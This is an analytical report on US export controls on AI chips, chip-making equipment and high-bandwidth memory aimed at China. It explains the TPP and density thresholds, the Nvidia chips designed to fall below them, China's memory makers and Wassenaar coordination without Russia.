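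Others were gloomier. Fuller quotes two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Luo Junwei and Li Shushen, who wrote that China's chip industry was entering a "dark forest" and called for more basic research. The government announced $143 billion in new support, mainly to reduce reliance on foreign equipment, but said in early 2023 that it was scaling this back because of the cost of COVID-19. Fuller suspects the cut may have been a feint.

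These reactions point to a possible weakness of the new aim. Under the sliding scale, Chinese chipmakers could expect to buy today's best tools in a few years, so they had less reason to choose cheaper but worse domestic ones. If they expect never to get those tools, they have a strong reason to help local suppliers improve. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that China adopted a policy in 2014 to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, so the state's ambition predates the speech. The new aim more likely influenced the chipmakers, which had until then preferred foreign tools.

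### Sullivan's defence since leaving office

Sullivan left office in January 2025 and has defended the policy since. He gave his fullest account that summer on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the original purpose was simply not to hand a serious competitor advanced chips, which are an input to military and intelligence power. He also supplied the third step of the argument himself, saying that because China's technology companies have close ties to its military, there was no way to enforce a distinction between chips for different purposes.

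The host, Nathan Labenz, raised the problem of the stopping point with Sullivan, saying that supporters of the controls had first wanted to deny China particular military uses, then the ability to build the best AI models, and now hoped only that the United States could run ten times as many AI agents. Sullivan conceded that generative AI had changed the administration's view of "what exactly is inside the yard", but he didn't know how the number of AI workers fitted in. He wanted the United States to reach very powerful AI first and thought that denying China high-end computing helped, but he didn't say how large a lead would be enough.

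Sullivan did set other limits. He opposed cutting economic ties with China, rejected regime change as a goal and said the controls were not meant to deny Chinese patients AI doctors. He expected the two countries to compete indefinitely, with no final victory for either. When Labenz asked whether both should renounce strategic dominance, Sullivan thought it was too early for such declarations. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he recalled his work to maintain the American lead in AI and urged both governments to discuss the technology's dangers.

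Labenz also compared the controls to the oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that restricting the most advanced chips and tools is much narrower than cutting off a country's oil, and that he had seen no evidence of China deciding it must go to war over the controls. He added that people who make this comparison often claim the controls don't work. That is a fair point against anyone who believes both, but Labenz said he expected the controls to work, at least for some years.

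In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that technology had become "the central front" in the rivalry with China. By then he was worried mainly about policy in Washington. On the podcast he had already criticised the Trump administration for promising to deny China high-end computing while allowing Nvidia to sell it the H20, an AI chip. In another interview, which TechYes reproduces, he described a classified exercise in which his staff had simulated an AI arms race with China. He admitted that they had not considered that the United States might roll back its own controls.

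## AI processors: the performance limits of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule also restricted which AI chips Chinese companies could buy. The most important were Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI developers use in large numbers to train models. A Taiwanese company manufactures them, so BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule to cover them.

### The 2022 test and the chips that avoided it

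The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be 4,800 or more. It also had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting traffic in both directions.

The transfer condition reflects how developers train large models. They split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip that computes quickly but transfers data slowly is less useful in a large cluster. BIS probably wanted to restrict chips suited to such clusters without restricting those used mostly on their own.

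Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just met both conditions. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia could therefore avoid the licence requirement just by slowing the links. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cut them to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800, which was a version of the newer H100. The H800 could do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of roughly 15,800. That was more than three times the limit, but the chip needed no licence because its links were below the speed threshold.

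Slower links between chips have a limited effect on training time because they delay only the exchange of data. Suppose a training job on A100s takes 100 hours, with 80 spent calculating and 20 exchanging data. If the links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600, the exchange takes 30 hours and the whole job takes 110. Programmers can hide some of the delay by letting chips calculate while data is still moving. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used such techniques to train a model on a few thousand H800s. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable" training capability.

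In the rule's first year BIS received fewer licence applications than it had expected, and chips that needed no licence are one likely reason.

### Total processing performance and performance density

Exporters also complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old calculation with *total processing performance* (TPP):

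TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results. If it handles numbers of different lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter has to exclude any speed gained by skipping zeros.

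Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on a common scale, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. The A100 does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 at either length.

BIS dropped the transfer condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. To prevent buyers from turning to a larger number of smaller chips, it also added a measure called *performance density*, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a maker can't lower the density by attaching a piece of older, cheaper silicon.

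Suppose a company splits the A100's design into three identical small chips. Each has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but also a third of the area, so its density is still about 6.0. This is just above the new limit of 5.92, so the rule covers all three. If the company splits the design into four, each chip has a TPP of 1,248 and falls outside the density limits, which start at a TPP of 1,600, but the buyer then has to connect four times as many chips.

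| TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, unless the TPP is 4,800 or more |

Nvidia's published figures for three of its chips give the following results.

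| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

Nvidia announced the H20 for the Chinese market in November 2023, along with two less powerful chips, the L20 and L2. The H20 is an H100 with fewer working cores. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400 and its performance density is below 3.2. Nvidia would have had to notify BIS if the chip had reached either threshold. AMD also designed chips to fall just under the limits.

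Nvidia gave up much more performance with the H20 than with the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed, but the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP on the same area of silicon. However, TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 has plenty of fast memory. That suits it to inference (running a finished model), which often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on how quickly it calculates.

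### Why the supercomputer measure missed AI chips

APP, the supercomputer measure, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientists need for precise simulations. AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That is 20 WT using the weight for ordinary processors or 60 WT using the one for vector processors, both below the Wassenaar limit of 70 WT. Its TPP is more than three times the level that requires a licence.

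The mismatch between APP and TPP has since grown. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 chips in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* and found that 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022. Nvidia has since given the space on its chips to AI arithmetic. Its best chip of 2025, the B300, does about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 0.4 WT, but 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 56,000. From the H100 to the B300, APP fell by a factor of more than 50 while TPP rose 3.5 times.

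A commenter complained to BIS that some computers now came under two inconsistent performance measures, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) and Total Processing Performance (TPP). BIS answered that the measures served different purposes, since APP adds up the performance of the chips in a computer and TPP applies to each chip.

### A fixed limit and a moving one

The 2022 limit did not rise as the best chips improved. Suppose the best chip has a TPP of 4,800 when officials set the limit, and the best chip's performance doubles every two years. Under a sliding scale, officials would keep the limit two doublings behind the best chip, while under a largest-lead policy they would fix it at 4,800.

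| Years later | Best chip (TPP) | Moving limit | Gap | Fixed limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 4 times | 4,800 | None |
| 2 | 9,600 | 2,400 | 4 times | 4,800 | 2 times |
| 4 | 19,200 | 4,800 | 4 times | 4,800 | 4 times |
| 6 | 38,400 | 9,600 | 4 times | 4,800 | 8 times |
| 8 | 76,800 | 19,200 | 4 times | 4,800 | 16 times |

For the first four years, a fixed limit set at the frontier is more generous than the sliding scale. After that it is stricter, and the gap between the frontier and the limit keeps doubling. If performance doubles every d years, then t years after officials set the limit, frontier performance is 2^(t ÷ d) times the limit.

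BIS set the limit below the frontier. The H100, already on the market in 2022, had a TPP 3.3 times the limit. At the assumed pace, that ratio would have passed 4 in about seven months.

The performance of Nvidia's chips has doubled in less than two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and every 1.32 years counting only the best chip of each year. At these rates, a gap that starts from parity grows to a factor of 18 or 23 over six years, compared with 8 if performance doubled every two years.

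These rates depend on which chips one includes. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 16-bit performance grew 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.25 years and opening a gap of about 6 times after six years. It covered many other companies' hardware and analysed the specialised AI units separately from the rest of each chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues are probably right to prefer their own rate here, because Nvidia's AI chips are by far the most widely used and compliance depends on a chip's best performance.

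They also estimated the gap under each set of rules by dividing the B300's TPP by that of the best Nvidia chip China could legally import:

- Under the 2022 rule, that chip was the H800, and the gap is 56,000 ÷ 15,800, or 3.54 times.
- Under the rules of early 2025, whose limits on TPP and density dated from October 2023, it was the H20, and the gap is 23.6 times.

A 23.6-fold gap is about 4.6 doublings, or six and a half years at the measured rate of one doubling every 1.43 years. In 2001, officials had spoken of a gap of three to four years for chip-making equipment. The potential gap returned to 3.54-fold when the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has the same TPP as the H800.

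The estimate for the 2022 rule is less reliable than it looks, because that rule did not cap TPP for chips with slow links. If it had stayed in force, Nvidia could have slowed the links on the B300 and sold it to China at full arithmetic speed, leaving no gap in TPP. The figure of 3.54 compares a chip from 2025 with one that Nvidia had designed for China before BIS changed the rule.

The figure of 23.6 depends heavily on 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is about three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, rather than the expected twice. At 8 bits its TPP is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, which is 15 times that of the H20. The higher figure is correct under the rule, but it overstates the gap for work that needs longer numbers. Memory size and bandwidth have also improved more slowly than arithmetic, doubling only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a buyer whose work depends on memory would fall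 behind less quickly than the TPP figures suggest.

### What caps the gap in practice

An export limit determines only what China can legally import. Once Chinese companies make a better chip than the ones they are allowed to buy, the limit stops affecting the gap between the best chips on each side. If China's own chips are a quarter as fast as the leader's and improve at the same rate, the leader's chips will stay four times as fast, however low the limit is and however long officials leave it there.

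China may already be close to that position. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C, the best AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. If so, the B300 was perhaps four times as powerful as the best chip available to a Chinese developer in 2025, and the figure of 23.6 measures only the gap in permitted imports.

But Huawei cannot make many of these chips. The study cites an estimate that its production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. A few good domestic chips are enough to close much of the gap in performance per chip without closing the gap in total computing power, so imports of weaker chips can still matter after domestic ones have overtaken them.

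BIS also tried to restrict chips designed in China. In 2023 it warned chip factories to check further if a Chinese customer ordered a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of China's progress may therefore be due to weak enforcement as well as Chinese engineering.

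Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, and the 2023 rule did not limit how many H20s a customer could buy. On paper, about 24 H20s match one B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar, so the H20s would cost roughly five times as much, not counting the extra electricity, buildings and links. Few companies would want to run their whole business this way, but a government could afford it for a few important projects.

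A smuggled B300 is as fast as a legal one, so smuggling closes the gap in chip speed for whoever gets the chips, leaving a gap in the number of chips. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. In response, it extended the licence requirement to many countries outside China through which buyers might divert chips, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to most other buyers in those countries.

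A licence requirement does not show officials where a chip goes after the sale. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide: verifying who uses a chip, detecting diversion through other countries, and stopping restricted buyers from combining weaker chips or renting computing power through the cloud. Del Sozzo and colleagues state that their estimates assume the controls are effective and suppliers outside the controls offer no comparable chips, so their figure of 23.6 is best read as an upper limit on the gap per chip at the end of 2025.

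### When ordinary products reach the limit

Consumer chips improve too, so a fixed performance limit eventually covers them, and by 2023 it already covered some. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the revised criteria covered high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips as well as those for training the most advanced models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, so that the new density limits would not catch more and more of them over time. Above 4,800, a company can sell such a chip to China after notifying BIS, but not to a military buyer. Under BIS guidance, the notice must include a data sheet or similar document showing whether the chip is for data centres or consumers. BIS expected 3,000 notices a year.

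Consumer chips are exempt from the density limits but still subject to a fixed TPP limit. A hypothetical laptop chip that does 40 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 320. If laptop chips double in performance every two years, they would reach the limit of 4,800 in just under eight years. At the same rate, a gaming chip that starts at half the limit would reach it in two years. Exporters would then have to notify BIS about ordinary computers.

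Officials could raise the limit, which would bring back a kind of sliding scale. They could instead rely more on the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips, but a buyer can put a gaming chip in a server regardless of the use listed on its data sheet. Gaming chips would be awkward to use in a large cluster but might be good enough for a smaller one.

In 2023 BIS asked for public comment on another approach, exempting chips that cannot work together in very large numbers. In its example, a product could contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links among them, but could exchange only 1 GB/s with anything outside. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to authenticate one another, so that a buyer could not simply add more. Such a product could train small and medium-sized models but would be of little use for the largest. This approach would in effect have restored the limit on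 communication that BIS had just dropped, but at a far lower level and with protection against tampering. BIS asked how much this would cost, how long it would take and whether anyone would buy the product.

BIS also said that it might need to re-evaluate the technical limits of its controls over time. It was replying to a commenter who had quoted Jake Sullivan's rejection of the sliding scale and warned that the United States could not keep a large lead if it alienated its allies and stopped companies from selling consumer technology. BIS said its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy. When it next rewrote the chip rules, in January 2025, it kept the limit at 4,800.

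## Memory chips: limits on factories and on high-bandwidth memory

Jake Sullivan called in 2022 for the largest possible lead in memory chips as well as logic chips, and the October rule that followed set limits for factories making either kind. The rule did not restrict sales of memory chips. BIS first restricted those sales in December 2024, and only for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies were importing to build their own AI processors.

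### DRAM, NAND and the memory bottleneck

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a processor is working on. Each cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses everything when the power goes off. NAND flash traps charge inside the cell, where it stays for years without power. NAND is much slower than DRAM, so phones and data centres use it for storage.

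High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight or more thin DRAM chips, joined by vertical wires through the silicon called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The stack sits beside the processor, so it can send data over about a thousand short lines at once.

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory because they can often calculate faster than memory can supply the numbers. Suppose a language model consists of 100 billion one-byte numbers, or 100 GB, and the memory delivers 4,000 GB per second. If the processor reads the whole model to produce each small piece of text, it can produce at most 40 pieces a second for one user. At two operations per number, that is 8 trillion operations a second, or 0.4 percent of the capacity of a processor rated at 2,000 trillion. Developers can use much more of that capacity by serving many users with each reading of the model, but every user's conversation also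 takes up memory.

### A separate measure for each kind

The limit for logic factories depends on the type of transistor and a generation label, neither of which is a good measure of memory technology. Capacitors are hard to shrink, so DRAM makers advance in small steps. They count four new generations between about 18 and 12 nm, but GAO's formula for logic chips gives only 1.2. NAND makers have mostly stopped shrinking their cells and stack them in layers instead, so they define generations by the number of layers.

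The 2022 rule used half-pitch for DRAM and the number of layers for NAND. In December 2024, BIS revised the DRAM test but left the NAND limit unchanged (Holland & Knight, 2024). It changed the DRAM test again in January 2025. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025) gives the new values.

| Factory makes | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
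|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 128 layers or more | Same | Same |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Cell area below 0.0019 µm², or more than 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², or more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 TSVs per chip |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping the half-pitch test. A factory could stay within the limit and still fit in more memory by using a more compact cell or stacking chips. The test also did not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

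A DRAM cell usually covers six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nm that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 nm², or 0.0019 µm², almost exactly the December limit. The new limit therefore changed little for factories using this layout, and BIS wrote that it did not intend to change the current effect of the control. But engineers are working on a layout that needs only four times the square. A factory with a half-pitch of 19 nm, which the 2022 test allowed, would have cells of 0.0022 µm² in the usual layout and 0.0014 µm² in the compact one. The December limit covers only the compact cells, while the January limit covers both, since it corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm in the usual layout. Real cells are often larger than the ideal, so in January BIS may have been correcting the number more than tightening the policy.

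The density test deals with stacking. A stack of eight 24-gigabit chips holds 192 gigabits. If its footprint is 110 mm², a plausible size, its density is 1.75 gigabits per mm², six times the December limit. A single chip from the same stack has a density of 0.22 gigabits per mm², which is above the January limit but below the December one. The difference matters if one factory makes the chips and another stacks them.

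### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The same December rule requires a licence to send China any memory with a *bandwidth density* (the stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB per second per square millimetre.

HBM3E is the generation that earned most of the industry's HBM revenue in mid-2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a Hungarian news item, gives it 1,024 data lines, each carrying at least 9.2 gigabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so the bandwidth is

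1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 = 1,178 GB per second

With the assumed footprint of 110 mm², the stack's bandwidth density is 10.7, more than five times the limit. To escape the control, the stack would have to cover 589 mm², nearly three-quarters of the area of Nvidia's H100 processor. The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 had left Nvidia room to design a weaker product for China, but no generation of HBM fell below this limit, and BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded it.

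As with processors, BIS based the control on density so that buyers could not avoid it by using more, smaller stacks. Licence applications for Chinese buyers face a presumption of denial, and a foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to stacks made abroad. There are two main exceptions. The first lets American and allied companies send stacks with a density below 3.3 GB per second per mm² to packaging plants in China without a licence, if such companies own the plants and account for every stack. For a 110 mm² stack, the limit is 363 GB per second, so the exception covers only old types. The second exempts HBM already packaged with a processor, because the limits on processors apply to the whole package. The rule therefore did not stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, which contains HBM. It was aimed at China's own AI chips, whose designers relied on imported stacks.

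### What CXMT and YMTC have reached

China has two large memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) for DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) for NAND. YMTC was already making 128-layer chips when the 2022 rule came out, and the United States put it on the Entity List that December. It has since sold chips with more than 200 layers. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that both companies are doing better than ever.

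CXMT has nearly caught up in ordinary DRAM. It had 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reports that CXMT was among the first to get LPDDR6, the newest memory standard for phones, into a phone on sale.

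CXMT did this without being on the Entity List, at least as of September 2025. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* suggests that Washington spared CXMT because the company had moved to comply with the factory limits and was an important customer of Japanese toolmakers. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that CXMT recalculated its chip features to fall below the 2022 limit. Both accounts may be right, since redefining a product to fall below a threshold is one way to comply with it. HardverFokusz.hu reports that CXMT's new HBM has 3,000 TSVs per layer, and the control begins above 3,000. That figure may be rounded, and the other two tests would still apply.

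CXMT has had more trouble with HBM. Earlier in 2026 it reportedly put off HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to the second half of the year (Wccftech, *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). In August it was making HBM3E in small quantities, as first reported in The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, and in October it planned limited production by the end of the year. Reuters' unnamed sources say that only 20 to 30 percent of the output is usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. Yields are sensitive to small defect rates because every layer in a stack must work. If each of eight layers has a 96 percent chance of being good and bonding properly, 72 percent of stacks work, but at 85 percent only 27 percent do.

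One source also told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4, so CXMT is one generation behind in name and about two in performance. In late November, Downing still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

### How far HBM limits China's AI chips

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, appears to have capacity to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC for its Ascend AI chips, and that SMIC's total capacity for 7 nm and below is 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. It forecasts that SMIC will stop being the bottleneck.

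Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*, which summarises SemiAnalysis, says Huawei had the factory capacity for 805,000 Ascend 910C chips a year but not the memory. The article also says Chinese firms had bought about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the controls. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.4 million chips, less than two years' production at full capacity. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made in Taiwan, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. At two dies per chip, these would run out at about the same time as the memory. SMIC could then make more dies, but no Chinese company could yet replace the Samsung stacks.

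All three accounts rely on SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI made its own estimate and agrees that HBM is the binding constraint on Huawei. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, counting stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. With Chinese HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. If the two figures are comparable, as much as three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output depends on something other than Chinese HBM.

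AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a more generous rough estimate, that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM dies in 2026. Assuming 70 percent are usable, it calculates that this would be enough for some 600,000 processors comparable to the H100. The calculation works only if each "die" is a complete stack (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 is about 610,000). At the yields Reuters reported, the same production would supply 175,000 to 260,000 processors. Even that looks too high for 2026, given how little HBM Chinese makers had produced by late November.

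Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. The controls are not the only cause, because memory is scarce everywhere. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DDR5 memory, and that AI demand has outrun supply. For every bit of HBM it makes, CXMT therefore gives up several bits of ordinary memory that it could sell at a good price.

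### South Korea's position

SK Hynix earned 50 percent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung earned 33 percent, and Micron, an American company, earned nearly all the rest. Controls on HBM therefore mostly affect two Korean firms. In 2022, according to American Affairs, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed that memory controls were needed. The United States did not need South Korea's consent to control HBM in 2024, because the foreign direct product rule covered stacks made in Korea.

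The control probably costs the Korean makers little for now, since other customers will take all the HBM they can produce. But Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the shortage could end in overcapacity, and the lost Chinese sales would then cost the firms more.

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. Both companies had validated end-user status until BIS withdrew it, effective 31 December 2025, so the plants now depend on BIS's licensing decisions. The 2022 policy was to judge allied-owned factories case by case. A strict reading of the policy of keeping the largest possible lead would call that into question, because Chinese engineers learn from working in a modern plant whoever owns it. But if BIS stops the Korean plants from upgrading, some of their Chinese customers will presumably turn to CXMT and YMTC.

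### Is a large lead easier to keep in memory?

The factory limits did not stop CXMT and YMTC from advancing in ordinary DRAM and NAND. The case for a very large lead is also weaker for these chips, because phone memory and storage do much less for AI or weapons design than fast processors do.

HBM is the best case for the policy so far. Three companies make nearly all of it, two in an allied country and one in the United States, so a refused buyer has no alternative supplier like Aixtron. A processor also needs several stacks of HBM, so a memory shortage holds back logic chips that SMIC could otherwise make. The Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing was pressing Washington to relax the HBM controls, which suggests that the Chinese government also sees HBM as valuable. However, the lead is mainly in quantity. Measured in generations, CXMT is no further behind in HBM than the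 old practice was meant to keep China in chip-making.

How long this constraint lasts depends on China's access to chipmaking equipment. McGuire, a former White House official, argues in his testimony *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that the United States can restrict advanced chips only while China cannot make them, so controls on tools matter most. The December 2024 package added equipment for making HBM, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes. But CXMT, the company most likely to replace the HBM that Washington was withholding, built its production on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. While it stayed off the Entity List, it could keep buying many American tools for work the controls did not cover. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to narrow the gap by 2030, and the quality of China's processors to be the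 main constraint again by then.

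## New controls without consensus: Russia's veto and the coordinated national lists

By autumn 2024, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands required licences to export immersion lithography machines that the Wassenaar list did not cover. They used national controls because adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

### What Russia can block and what members still agree

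Members adopt list changes at a plenary held only once a year. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, which William Reinsch co-wrote in late 2024, says it can take up to three years to add a new technology. The paper adds that Russia values its membership as a source of international status and uses it to veto proposals that could harm its interests. The other members cannot remove Russia, because the Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member and creating one would require Russia's consent.

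Wassenaar members have continued to agree on some changes despite Russia's obstruction, although *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, from the Dutch industry body Holland High Tech, makes that obstruction sound total. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists two new controls, on sub-orbital spacecraft and on know-how for producing metal alloy powders for advanced 3D printing. Members also clarified an entry on epitaxy-covered substrates, which are wafers with a thin crystal layer already grown on them.

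In December 2025, members clarified the entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement that year. The statement also lists removals, but no new controls. It does not mention quantum computers, AI chips or lithography machines, which several members were by then controlling on their own. Because members negotiate in private, it is hard to tell which proposals Russia blocked and which failed for other reasons. Without Russia, 41 governments would still have to agree, including India and Turkey.

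South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year. News outlets had reported no outcome by 5 December.

### Matching entries without a joint vote

American and European officials discussed continuing as "Wassenaar minus one" at a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The phrase could mean expelling Russia, founding a new body without it, or leaving the Arrangement unchanged while like-minded members added the same items to their national lists. A new body would have been awkward because many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists. CSIS also found that European governments were wary of a group that would appear openly aimed at China.

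In practice, members took the last course. The Arrangement does not stop a government from controlling more than the common lists require, so a group of states can agree on a text and each adopt it under its own law. Members had probably already done much of the drafting in Vienna. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 engineering companies, urged them to implement the proposals they had discussed there, whatever Russia did.

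| Date | Government | Main chip-making and computing items |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors |
| June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| July 2024 | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chip-making equipment, know-how for gate-all-around transistors |
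| September 2024 | Netherlands | Advanced chip-making equipment |
| September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| November 2025 | EU | Quantum computers, equipment for deposition, lithography and etching, programmable logic chips |
| November 2026 | EU | More deposition, EUV and wafer-cleaning equipment, more advanced computing chips |
| December 2026 (planned) | United Kingdom | Chip-making equipment, advanced computing |

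Chipmakers use gate-all-around transistors, which are non-planar, in their most advanced logic chips. Engineers use scanning electron microscopes to inspect features too small to see with an optical microscope.

### The American licence exception

The US rule of 6 September 2024 linked these national measures by requiring licences for the new items but making an exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. If Japan controls the same microscope as the United States, a company in Japan needs a Japanese licence to re-export it to China, so requiring an American licence for the shipment to Japan would add little.

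The exception applies item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not gate-all-around know-how can receive only the computers without an American licence. Japan, Australia and nine European countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. South Korea, the largest producer of high-bandwidth memory, was not among them.

This gives a government a commercial reason to copy an entry, since its companies can then buy the American goods with less delay. CSIS says experts see this kind of licensing as the future of export controls, and calls the result a de facto multilateral regime. It is looser than Wassenaar because Washington alone decides whose controls count as equivalent. CSIS also warns that the exception depends on governments knowing which companies matter in each technology. If they overlook an important supplier, the item can still reach a restricted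 buyer.

### The EU's "500 series"

National lists caused a particular problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a company could move a controlled item from one member state to another that did not adequately control it, and export it from there.

EU law already offered a partial remedy. A member state notifies its national list to the Commission, which publishes it, and other member states may then require licences for the same items under Article 10 of the dual-use regulation. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new compilation in July 2026. However, the other states are not obliged to require licences, so a company could avoid the control by exporting from one that does not.

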